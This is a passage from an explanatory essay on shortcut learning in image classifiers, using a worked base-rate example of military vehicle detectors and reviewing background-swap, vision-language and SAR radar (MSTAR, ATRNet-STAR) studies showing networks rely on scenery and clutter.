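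How early a network learns a spurious feature also depends on how prominent the feature is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, the network learns the spurious feature faster than the genuine one early in training if βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and genuine features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.5, the spurious feature predicts the label no better than chance, the left side is zero, and the condition is not met. At α = 0.9, the factor in brackets is 0.8, so the network learns the spurious feature faster if it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the genuine one. The paper deliberately does not strictly define "strength", so a builder can't simply measure the two strengths in drone video and apply the formula.

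The strength of simplicity bias can depend on how a network is trained. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common procedures for adjusting a network's parameters, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, on artificial data with a simple spurious feature and a complex genuine one. Networks trained with Adam used more of the genuine feature, relied less on the spurious one and did better on the test. Two teams with the same military data might therefore get detectors that depend on darkness to different degrees because they chose different training procedures, without either team realising that the choice could affect civilians.

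### Why more of the same data doesn't help

A larger dataset removes spurious correlations that arise by chance. If a builder has ten hostile vehicles and eight happen to be white, the next thousand will probably show that colour is irrelevant. But if raids take place at night, the next thousand hostile vehicles will also come from night raids. The builder will get a more precise estimate of how often hostile vehicles in raid footage appear in the dark, and darkness will look like a more reliable sign of hostility.

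Sanyal and colleagues found that, in an artificial problem where some of the labels were wrong, a larger training set improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data. At a constant error rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and a model that fits all of them has to use more irrelevant features. When the labels were correct, the extra data did not reduce accuracy on shifted data.

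Training data with different combinations of features, such as civilians at night and fighters by day, might help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the brute-force approach as growing the training data until it covers "all possible combinations of features". This is difficult because even ten features that are each present or absent produce 1,024 combinations for each label, and some, such as fighters at a wedding in daylight, might never be recorded.

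### A worked example

In this invented example, a builder has a training set in which half the vehicles are hostile and half are civilian, a common split because it provides plenty of examples of both. The detector receives two cues for each vehicle: whether it is moving at night, and whether a mounted weapon is visible. 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 10 per cent of civilian ones move at night. The weapon cue is present for 70 per cent of hostile vehicles and 1 per cent of civilian ones, perhaps because some civilians carry pipes or drilling equipment that looks like a gun.

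A detector that used night movement alone would correctly classify 90 per cent of the hostile vehicles and 90 per cent of the civilian ones, for an accuracy of 90 per cent. One that used the weapon alone would correctly classify 70 per cent of the hostile vehicles and 99 per cent of the civilian ones, an average of 84.5 per cent. Night movement is therefore the more accurate cue on this data.

A detector can also combine the two cues. The calculation is simplest if they are independent within each class, so that, for example, armed and unarmed civilians are equally likely to drive at night. Each cue then has a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often it occurs among hostile vehicles than among civilian ones. The ratio is 90/10, or 9, for night movement and 30/99, or about 0.3, for the absence of a visible weapon. Multiplying them gives about 2.7 for a vehicle moving at night with no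 visible weapon. Since the two classes are equally common in the training data, the detector estimates the odds that this vehicle is hostile at 2.7 to 1 and flags it. It also flags an armed vehicle in daylight, whose ratio is 70 × 1/9, or about 7.8. It clears only vehicles with neither cue. This rule catches 97 per cent of the hostile vehicles and clears 89.1 per cent of the civilian ones, for an accuracy of about 93 per cent.

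The army then uses the detector in a district with 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are hostile. It is harvest time, and 30 per cent of civilian vehicles move at night. Everything else is the same as in training.

| Cues | Hostile vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Detector's estimate that the vehicle is hostile | Actual share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night and weapon | 12.6 | 29.9 | 99.8% | 29.6% |
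| Night, no weapon | 5.4 | 2,964.1 | 73% | 0.18% |
| Day and weapon | 1.4 | 69.9 | 89% | 2.0% |
| Day, no weapon | 0.6 | 6,916.1 | 3% | 0.01% |

The counts are averages, so they include fractions of vehicles. The detector flags everything in the top three rows, about 3,080 vehicles, of which some 19 are hostile. Its precision is about 0.6 per cent, so a soldier who trusted its flags would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. A detector that used the weapon alone would flag about 114 vehicles, 14 of them hostile, for a precision of about 12 per cent. It would be safer for civilians, but it would miss six hostile vehicles, while the combined rule misses fewer than one. The combined rule catches five more hostile vehicles but also flags nearly 3,000 more civilian ones.

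Nearly all of those come from the second row. In this district, 0.2 per cent of all vehicles are hostile, and the share is slightly lower among night vehicles without a weapon. The detector still rates each of these as 73 per cent likely to be hostile.

### The wrong indicator and the neglected base rate

The detector has two faults that are easy to confuse. It uses an indicator whose meaning changed between training and use, and it assumes that half of all vehicles are hostile, when the actual share (the base rate) is one in 500.

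Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows where each error enters. If H is "hostile", C is "civilian" and E is the evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | C) × P(C)].

P(H | E), the probability that a vehicle is hostile given the evidence, is easy to confuse with P(E | H), the probability of seeing that evidence on a hostile vehicle. With both cues present, P(E | H) is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. For a civilian vehicle, P(E | C) at field rates is 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003. The base rate P(H) is 0.002, so Bayes' rule gives P(H | E) as 0.00126 / (0.00126 + 0.00299), or about 30 per cent. Even a vehicle that moves at night with what looks like a mounted gun is therefore more likely to be civilian than hostile. The evidence raises the probability that it is hostile about 150-fold, but that probability starts at only one in 500.

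The builder could correct the base rate and leave the indicator unchanged. The detector's calculation would then reflect how rare hostile vehicles are, but it would still use a figure of 10 per cent for civilians who drive at night. It would flag a vehicle only if both cues were present, and it would estimate a 56 per cent chance that such a vehicle was hostile when the true figure is 30. It would flag about 43 vehicles instead of 3,080, and 13 of the 43 would be hostile.

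If the detector learned that 30 per cent of civilians drive at night but kept the same base rate, it would no longer flag a vehicle for night movement without a weapon. It would flag exactly the same vehicles as the rule that uses the weapon alone. It would flag 114 vehicles with a precision of 12 per cent, yet rate each one as at least 90 per cent likely to be hostile.

If the builder corrected both, no vehicle in the district would reach 50 per cent, and the detector would flag nothing. That would be accurate, because no vehicle is probably hostile on this evidence. A commander could lower the threshold and send someone to check the 43 vehicles with both cues, knowing that about 30 of them belong to civilians.

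In this example, the low base rate reduces precision more than the harvest traffic does. If civilians had kept to their old habits, the original detector would still have flagged about 1,090 of them, with a precision under 2 per cent. The harvest traffic nearly triples that number. An army can therefore still get mostly false alarms after fixing a detector's shortcuts, and it can still be overconfident about particular vehicles if it allows only for the base rate.

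Overall accuracy would not have revealed the rarity problem, because a program that labelled every vehicle in the district "civilian" would be right 99.8 per cent of the time but find no fighters.

The calculation also assumed that the cues are independent, which favours the detector. Suppose the civilians with apparent weapons are mostly guards who escort crops to market after dark. If all of them drive at night, there are about 100 civilian vehicles with both cues instead of 30, and the probability that such a vehicle is hostile falls from 30 per cent to 11 per cent. As in the farmer's case, two signs that share a cause are being counted as separate pieces of evidence.

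### Does prediction need causes?

A detector's builder could fairly object that none of this is a reason to care about causes. Doctors diagnose from symptoms, which don't cause the disease, and a detector that finds fighters by their habits is useful if it finds them. Bell and Wang accept the general point. The brightness of the night would predict the tides reasonably well, because the moon affects both and its cycle is regular.

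Good evidence supports the objection. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt compared models that used only features that almost certainly cause the outcome with models that used every available feature. They tested both on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and politics, using familiar data and data from a different population. The models with all the features were more accurate on every task in both settings. Adding features that the outcome causes, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes, improved accuracy in the new population.

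Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that these datasets hardly tested the danger, because many of the non-causal features had almost the same relation to the outcome in the old and new populations. Several of the supposedly causal features had shifted more. They then generated artificial data in which they controlled the shift. A model that used every feature predicted better while the non-causal features kept their relation to the outcome, but a model that used only the cause predicted better when that relation reversed. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Nastl and Hardt had also found in artificial data that causal features predict better only after a strong shift.

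So a correlation is enough while the conditions that produce it stay fixed, and a builder who relies on night driving assumes that they will. In a war, those conditions can change in several ways. Civilian traffic may change, as it did at harvest time in the example. The army may move the detector to a district with different customs, or use it after most of the fighters have left, which lowers the base rate. Fighters also have good reason to change their habits once vehicles start to explode at night, unlike people with diabetes, who don't change their blood pressure to mislead a survey.

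Arjovsky and colleagues give a small mathematical example that shows why training can favour a symptom over a cause. A quantity X₁ causes Y with random noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂ with noise of variance 1. The best predictor of Y in the training data gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, the symptom X₂ gets 91 per cent of the weight, because it tracks Y much more closely than the cause does. If someone then sets X₂ to an arbitrary value, the prediction changes with it, and the error can be arbitrarily large.

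In the invented district, the 20 hostile drivers could switch to daytime. The combined rule would then catch only the 14 with visible weapons but still flag the same 3,064 civilian vehicles, so its precision would fall below 0.5 per cent. Night driving would now indicate a civilian, but the detector would still treat it as nine-to-one evidence of a hostile driver. Fighters can also hide a gun under a tarpaulin, though they have to uncover it to use it. An indicator probably lasts longer if it is harder for fighters to give up, so heavy weapons should remain useful indicators for longer than prepaid phone cards.

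An army would be much more likely to notice the change in civilian traffic than the change in fighters' traffic. More than 99 per cent of the vehicles in the district are civilian, so the share of all traffic that moves at night is almost exactly the same as the share of civilian traffic that does. Anyone who counted vehicles could see that this share had risen from about 10 per cent to 30, without knowing who the drivers were. If all the fighters switched to daytime, the share would fall from 30.1 per cent to 29.9, which nobody would notice.

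## Experiments on everyday images

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned the label "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five highest-scoring labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

A few photographs aren't enough to show why the service failed, because a cow on a beach may also be farther from the camera or in different light. Researchers have since run larger experiments on ordinary photographs, where they can change the surroundings and still check the label by looking at the picture.

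### Familiar animals in new places

Beery and her colleagues used images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They selected 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, showing 15 kinds of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes. They trained a network on images taken on even-numbered days at ten sites, then tested it on images taken on odd-numbered days at the same sites and on images from nine other sites.

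The network misclassified 19 per cent of the animals at familiar sites and 41 per cent at new ones. A photographer's habits can't explain the difference, because nobody chose when to take the pictures. Unfamiliar species probably can't either, since the mix of animals was similar in both tests. Adding more pictures from the same sites hardly helped. In a version of the test with close crops of the animals, using half the images from each site instead of a quarter raised accuracy at new sites from 80.6 to 83.0 per cent, and using all of them raised it only to 83.4.

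The results on cropped images also suggest that the background was not the only cause of the errors. Cropping removed most of the scene and cut the error rate to 8 per cent at familiar sites and 20 per cent at new ones, so the network was still more than twice as likely to make a mistake at a new site. New sites also differ in camera, angle and light. The experiment therefore showed that accuracy at familiar sites is a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, but it did not identify which feature the network had relied on.

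Programs that only had to locate an animal, without naming it, did much better. On a score out of 100 that reflects both missed animals and false alarms, they fell from about 77 at familiar sites to about 71 at new ones. When they could use the most confident result from a short burst of pictures, they scored about 85 at both. By analogy, a military detector moved to a new district might still find vehicles but become much worse at identifying their type. Researchers still use these photographs to study how programs perform in new places. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the African savanna.

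### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the background matters by changing it and leaving the object alone. The study used photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, sorted into nine broad categories, including dogs, birds, insects and vehicles. Random guessing would therefore be right 11 per cent of the time.

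They began with a background-only test, in which the researcher removes the object to see whether the network can still "recognise" it. They covered each object with a strip copied from its surroundings and trained networks on the altered images. These networks had never seen the objects but classified roughly 40 to 50 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, which shows that the background contains information about the label. Part of the score may have come from the size of the patch, though, because a network trained only on objects against black classified about 23 per cent of the patched images correctly.

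In a more informative test, Xiao and colleagues examined whether networks use the background when the object is in plain view. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from a random image, either in the same category or in any of the nine categories. For example, they might paste an insect onto a leaf from another insect photograph, or onto a road from a vehicle photograph. Cutting left the same rough edges in both sets, so a difference in accuracy had to come from the kind of background.

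One network trained on the nine categories got 89.9 per cent right with matching backgrounds and 75.6 per cent with random ones, a gap of 14.3 points. Across all the networks trained this way, the gap was between 13 and 22 points. It was only 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, but a smaller gap doesn't always mean a network was more accurate when the scene was misleading. A network of the same design as the first, but trained on all of ImageNet, got 76.3 per cent right with random backgrounds, almost the same as the first. Its gap was smaller mainly because matching backgrounds helped it less.

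Xiao and colleagues then trained a network on the images with random backgrounds, so that the scene no longer predicted the label. It was 17.3 points more accurate on random backgrounds than a network trained on the original photographs, and it scored about 15 per cent on background-only images, close to guessing. This is strong evidence that the dependence on backgrounds came from the link between scenes and labels in the training data. The new network was less accurate on the original photographs because their backgrounds did help predict the label.

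For 87.5 per cent of the objects in the study, the researchers found a background that made a network give the background's category instead of the object's. They had searched for the worst background for each object, so the figure does not measure how often networks fail in ordinary use. It would matter more to an army whose enemy can choose the background by choosing where to park its vehicles.

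The same experiments are also some of the best evidence that networks learn to recognise the object itself. With random backgrounds, every network Xiao and colleagues tested was right between 54 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. These networks used both the object and the scene, unlike the ones Shah and colleagues trained on artificial data, which ignored all but the simplest feature. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, although they were better at using backgrounds too.

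### Waterbirds

Xiao and colleagues mostly used correlations already present in their training photographs, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately created one in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Like the tank story, the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

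A standard network learned to classify every training image correctly, including those 56 exceptions, but it did not learn a rule that worked reliably on new exceptions. On new images that followed the same pattern, it was right 97.3 per cent of the time on average but only 60.0 per cent of the time in its worst group.

The average could hide even worse results. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped the training early, average accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, to 93.8 per cent, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 6.7 per cent. A buyer who compared the two networks by their averages would have thought them nearly equal. (The researchers' main aim was to find training methods that protect the worst group.)

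They saw the same pattern in images that weren't made by pasting pictures together. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, very few of the blond people are men. A network that sorted these faces by hair colour was right 94.8 per cent of the time on average, but only 41.1 per cent of the time in its worst group. The problem also appeared in text. A language model judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, using data where words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction. Its accuracy averaged 82.5 per cent but fell to 65.7 per cent in its worst group.

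Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong, and researchers now also use a corrected version, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) does. Errors matter more when a group has so few images. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that training methods that did well on Waterbirds did only somewhat better than other methods on CelebA, and tended to do worse on a third benchmark, NICO++. A score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of how a network will behave with a different shortcut.

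### The thermometer that became a gun

In April 2020, when many countries were checking travellers for fever, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tested Google Vision Cloud, a commercial image-labelling service, on two photographs of people holding thermometers. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that the service labelled the picture of a dark-skinned person "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device".

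A second demonstration was closer to an experiment because it edited one image instead of comparing two photographs, which differ in many ways. The service applied the label "gun" to a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand. When someone laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand, the label changed to "monocular". The thermometer and the shape of the hand stayed the same, but the patch may also have hidden shadows and altered the contrast.

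Tracy Frey, a product director at Google, called the result "unacceptable" and apologised. She said that Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tested several images herself and thought the labelling might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. The demonstration is consistent with both views, because skin colour can change the label on one image even if dark-skinned people don't receive more false "gun" labels overall. Error rates by skin tone would settle the question, but Frey's published statement doesn't include any.

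According to AlgorithmWatch, the training data probably contained few thermometers and showed dark-skinned people more often in violent scenes. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside Google could check it. Google's fix may not have involved the training data. Frey said that Google had adjusted the confidence scores for firearms, and by 6 April the service no longer returned "gun" for the image. Changing the scores, or the threshold for showing a label, can remove an embarrassing answer while the network still uses the same features.

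Google had gone further after its photo service labelled two dark-skinned people "gorillas" in 2015. According to a Wired report that AlgorithmWatch cites, the service stopped returning that label, even for photos of gorillas. A photo service is still useful without one label, but a military detector that never reported a gun would be useless for finding armed men.

### Do larger models solve the problem?

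The networks in these experiments learned from at most about a million photographs. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, often hundreds of millions or billions of pairs from the web. Some score how well a picture fits a caption, and others answer questions about the picture. A model trained on pictures of pickups in deserts, car parks and wedding processions might depend less on any one setting.

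*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this on 194 caption-matching models, the largest with 3.6 billion parameters. In the hardest test, UrbanCars, models must distinguish "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" ones, such as jeeps and pickups. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene beside another object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Car type, scene and object form eight combinations, and a model's score is its accuracy on its worst combination. The researchers didn't train the models on these pictures, so any shortcut came from the models' earlier training.

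The correlation between the models' ranking by size and their ranking by performance (1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship) was 0.68 for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, 0.48 for the worst group in CelebA and 0.05 for the worst group in UrbanCars. Two models with almost identical ImageNet accuracy, 83.1 and 83.0 per cent, scored 86.4 and 31.2 per cent on UrbanCars, where random guessing would score 50.

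In comparisons where only the model's size differed, larger models were on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars average overstates the harm, since larger models did better in 12 of the comparisons and worse in 13, but it's still true that increasing size didn't reliably help.

Better training data seems to have helped more. The amount of data correlated with UrbanCars scores at 0.41. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7 per cent in their worst group, against 54.1 per cent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different sets of models, so model design may account for some of it. The benefit of more data is compatible with the camera-trap result, because a larger web collection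 probably adds new settings, whereas the extra camera-trap pictures came from the same ten sites.

### Seeing objects that aren't there

Models that answer questions about images can report an object because its usual surroundings are present, a mistake that would be especially dangerous in targeting. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured this in five models. For each kind of object, the researchers used a language model to list things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and a separate detector to find the photographs where each cue was most and least evident. They then asked the five models whether the object was there. The table gives the results, in per cent, on COCO, a set of everyday scenes.

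| Model | Finds a present object, with cue | Finds a present object, without cue | Reports an absent object, with cue | Reports an absent object, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Every model missed more objects in unusual surroundings and falsely detected more in typical surroundings. Qwen3.5, from 2026, had the lowest rates of false detections in this test but the highest of the five models on a set of ImageNet photographs, where it detected absent objects in 18.8 per cent of images with the cue and 1.9 per cent of those without it. The differences are larger than a random cue would produce, because the researchers reported the strongest cue they found for each object.

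Photographs with and without a road differ in other ways, so Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the parts of each image that contained the object before three of the models processed the image. On COCO, Qwen2-VL reported the missing object in 35.3 per cent of images with the cue and 15.1 per cent of those without it. The deletion makes the images look strange, which probably raised both figures, but the cue still made a difference. Warning the models about misleading backgrounds didn't reliably help.

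*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives still higher rates. Before correction, the model reported absent objects in 56 to 65 per cent of test images that contained only the background or another cue. False-sighting rates across these studies range from under 7 to 65 per cent, depending largely on how the researchers chose or altered the images. None of these rates measures how often models make such errors in everyday use.

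Selection matters even more in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 124 multiple-choice questions about photographs in which a misleading cue points to the wrong answer. For example, an open umbrella on a sunny day may lead a model to answer that it is raining. The best of 15 models got 37.9 per cent right, less than the 40.7 per cent expected from guessing, although the models scored between 64 and 85 per cent on ordinary questions.

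Yang and colleagues started with 55,911 questions and kept the 11,225 that the model GPT-4o got wrong. After people and programs checked the cause of the errors, 124 questions remained, about 0.2 per cent of the original set. The strict filters probably removed some real cases, but the models fail on this test partly because the researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed. The results are therefore better evidence that these errors persist and occur across different models than that they are common.

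On CelebA, one of the older tests, Qwen2-VL recognised 96.6 per cent of the blond men without special training, whereas the 2019 network scored 41.1 per cent in its worst group. When Qwen2-VL's answers differed from the dataset's labels, Hosseini and colleagues found that the hair colour was often unclear even to people. Broad training appears to have nearly eliminated that shortcut.

On Waterbirds, by contrast, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on landbirds was still much lower on water (64.0 per cent) than on land (96.0 per cent), even though it had not had the skewed training that caused the problem in 2019. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that the pasted pictures may confuse models for other reasons, but clumsy pasting alone wouldn't explain such a large gap between land and water. None of these studies tested the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

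### From birds to hostile vehicles

All the background tests depend on the label staying true when the scene changes. A gull on a forest floor is still a waterbird, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. The label "hostile" may change with the scene, because it can depend on where an object is and how it is used. If a detector changed its answer when a pickup was moved from a farm to a gun position, the background swap couldn't show whether the detector was using a shortcut or relevant evidence.

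The percentages don't apply to military detectors either. None of these experiments used military data or trained a network to separate hostile people and vehicles from civilian ones. A truck in drone video may cover only a few dozen pixels, which could make a detector depend more on the surroundings than networks do with a close-up of a dog. But if fighters and civilians use the same roads, the surroundings may predict the label so poorly that the detector learns to rely on them very little.

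The mechanism is much more likely to carry over, because Xiao and colleagues could weaken a network's dependence on backgrounds by breaking the link between background and label in its training data. Where a military label describes the object itself, researchers can also reuse the experiments almost unchanged. For example, a detector that labels a tank in a supermarket car park as a delivery van is wrong, because the setting doesn't change what the object is.

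## Experiments on radar images of vehicles

Researchers have repeated the background tests on radar images of real military vehicles. The best-known public collection labels each image with the type of vehicle, such as a T-72 tank, so a recogniser has made a mistake if its output for the same vehicle changes with the ground around it.

Armed forces use synthetic aperture radar (SAR) because it forms images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. An aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into a picture of how strongly each patch of ground reflects them. Metal edges and corners on a vehicle appear as bright points. The vehicle blocks the pulses from the ground behind it, which appears as a dark shadow. The rest of the image is clutter, the radar term for the speckled return from grass, soil or buildings. The shadow's shape is valid evidence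 of the vehicle's type because it depends on the vehicle, but the clutter depends only on the place.

### Ten vehicles on grass

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory released the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) collection of radar images in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle: two tanks, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, four other armoured vehicles, a truck and a bulldozer. Civilians also use trucks and bulldozers, so even a perfect score on MSTAR would not show that a recogniser can identify who is hostile.

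*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) described MSTAR as the field's standard benchmark but also pointed out its weaknesses. More than half of studies on radar target recognition still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

In the usual test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) of 17 degrees, then classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Networks get about 99 per cent right. A vehicle looks much the same at both angles, and the ground hardly changes either. MSTAR covers three grasslands, but Liu and colleagues note that most of the public images come from one of them.

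Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that the height, density and water content of vegetation all affect its radar echo. They measured how bright each vehicle was compared with the ground around it. This ratio differed from one type of vehicle to another, and the differences were much the same in the training and test images. A network can therefore learn to associate a certain brightness of grass with a certain vehicle, and doing so will raise its score on the usual test. The differences may have arisen because the crews left each vehicle on its own patch of field, or imaged different vehicles on wetter and drier days, but the details that could settle this are not public.

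### Twenty years of warnings

Radar engineers noticed the problem before deep networks arrived. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces the observation to papers from 2004 and 2005, in which Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter that was identical in the training and test images. They warned against expecting the same scores in real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone, and it was right more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

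Belloni, Aouf and Balleri (2020), in *Explainability of deep SAR ATR through feature analysis*, hid parts of the images from a trained network. By Shaya's account, the network's accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent when they removed the clutter and to 27 per cent when they masked the vehicle. On those figures, the grassy background mattered almost as much to the network's accuracy as the vehicle did.

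The figures probably overstate how much the network needed the clutter. It had been trained only on complete images, so part of the fall may have occurred because a vehicle with nothing around it was unlike its training images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing reported an accuracy of 97.2 per cent for a network given only the vehicle and 77.0 per cent for one given only the shadow. The vehicle evidently contains nearly all the information a network needs. Yet a map of the regions that influenced their network on complete images showed that it had relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types.

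Changing the ground is a fairer test than deleting it, because the result still looks like a radar image. When Geng and colleagues swapped the ground in the test images, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained two networks on crops of different sizes, and accuracy fell as the crops included more ground.

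Unlike the other studies, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) used three methods of finding which parts of an image affect the output and reported that its MSTAR network classified vehicles from the target alone. This may be true of that network, because networks trained on the same images can differ considerably in how much they use the ground.

### Dividing a score among vehicle, shadow and ground

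Li and colleagues measured those differences in eight networks with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the vehicle, the shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct vehicle type. They covered regions with faint random noise and recorded the score for each of the eight combinations of covered and uncovered regions.

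A region's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which someone could uncover the regions. For n regions, it is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is a set of regions that are already visible, |S| is the number of regions in it, and v(S) is the score with only those visible. The sum runs over every S that leaves out region i.

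In an invented example, the score is 0 with everything covered, 4 with only the vehicle visible, 1 with only the shadow and 2 with only the clutter. It is 5 for vehicle and shadow, 8 for vehicle and clutter, 3 for shadow and clutter, and 12 for the whole image. Uncovering the clutter first adds 2. Uncovering it second adds 4 if the vehicle is already visible and 2 if the shadow is. Uncovering it last adds 7. The clutter's value is the average over the six possible orders, and it comes first in two of them and last in two, so its value is (2 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7 + 7)/6, or 4. The same procedure gives 6 to the vehicle and 2 to the shadow, so the clutter accounts for a third of the total score.

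In the real networks, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent, and in four of the eight it was larger than the vehicle's. The most accurate network, which classified 98.2 per cent of the test images correctly, also had the largest clutter share, at 49.7 per cent against 27.4 for the vehicle. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have selected the network that depended most on the background. The shares describe scores, so a share of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half the answers would be wrong on different ground. They also depend on what the researchers use to cover a region of the image.

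In one small network, the clutter's share rose early in training, much as theories of simplicity bias predict. In the same network, the vehicle's contribution was negative for the four vehicle types that stood out least from the ground, so covering the vehicle with noise would on average have raised the score for the correct answer.

Li and colleagues then randomly adjusted the brightness of the clutter so that it no longer differed systematically between vehicle types. This made the networks use the clutter less, which confirms that brightness was one of the clues. The larger networks still used it quite heavily, apparently because they could learn the texture of the ground, which the adjustment did not change.

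### Removing the vehicle

MSTAR is old and small, so these results might have been peculiar to it. Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. The new dataset contains images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses, vans and trucks, in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this includes each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems.

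Shaya's study, a single-author preprint with public code, compares four kinds of input from MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. The first is the full image. The second has a blank square over the vehicle, which leaves only the background, and the third keeps only what is inside that square. The fourth contains only the square's position, to check whether a vehicle's type can be predicted from its place in the frame. The square is the same size for every vehicle within a test, so it can't reveal the vehicle's size.

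A separate network was trained on each kind of input. Most of the experiments used ConvNeXt-Small, a network already trained on ordinary photographs. Some used SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 radar images. Foundation models are trained on broad data so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Guessing | ConvNeXt, full image | ConvNeXt, background only | ConvNeXt, vehicle only | SARATR-X, full image | SARATR-X, background only |
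|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10.0 | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 79.2 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 2.5 | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 91.3 | 67.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 2.5 | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 16.8 | 6.0 |

For the background-only result on MSTAR, the blank square covered 96 by 96 pixels of an image 128 pixels wide. This left only a frame of grass 16 pixels thick, but the network still identified the missing vehicle correctly almost three times in four. A much smaller network, trained from scratch, was correct 61.8 per cent of the time with the same frame.

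The newer collection has the same weakness. With the vehicle removed, the network was right 25 times as often as chance. The position of the square explains very little of this, since a network given only the position scored 5.2 per cent.

The vehicle's shadow might explain some of it. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a truck 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 11 metres long. The blank square on ATRNet-STAR is 80 pixels wide, probably 10 to 12 metres, so the end of a long shadow could extend past it and reveal the truck's height. On MSTAR, enlarging the square from 64 pixels to 96 would have hidden much more of the shadow, but it lowered accuracy only from 74.9 per cent to 73.3, so shadows can't explain much of the MSTAR result.

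The way ATRNet-STAR divides its images matters more. For the test on familiar scenes, it splits them at random, with 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing. Shaya warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random split puts some in each set. A network could do well on the background by memorising the patch of ground where each vehicle stood.

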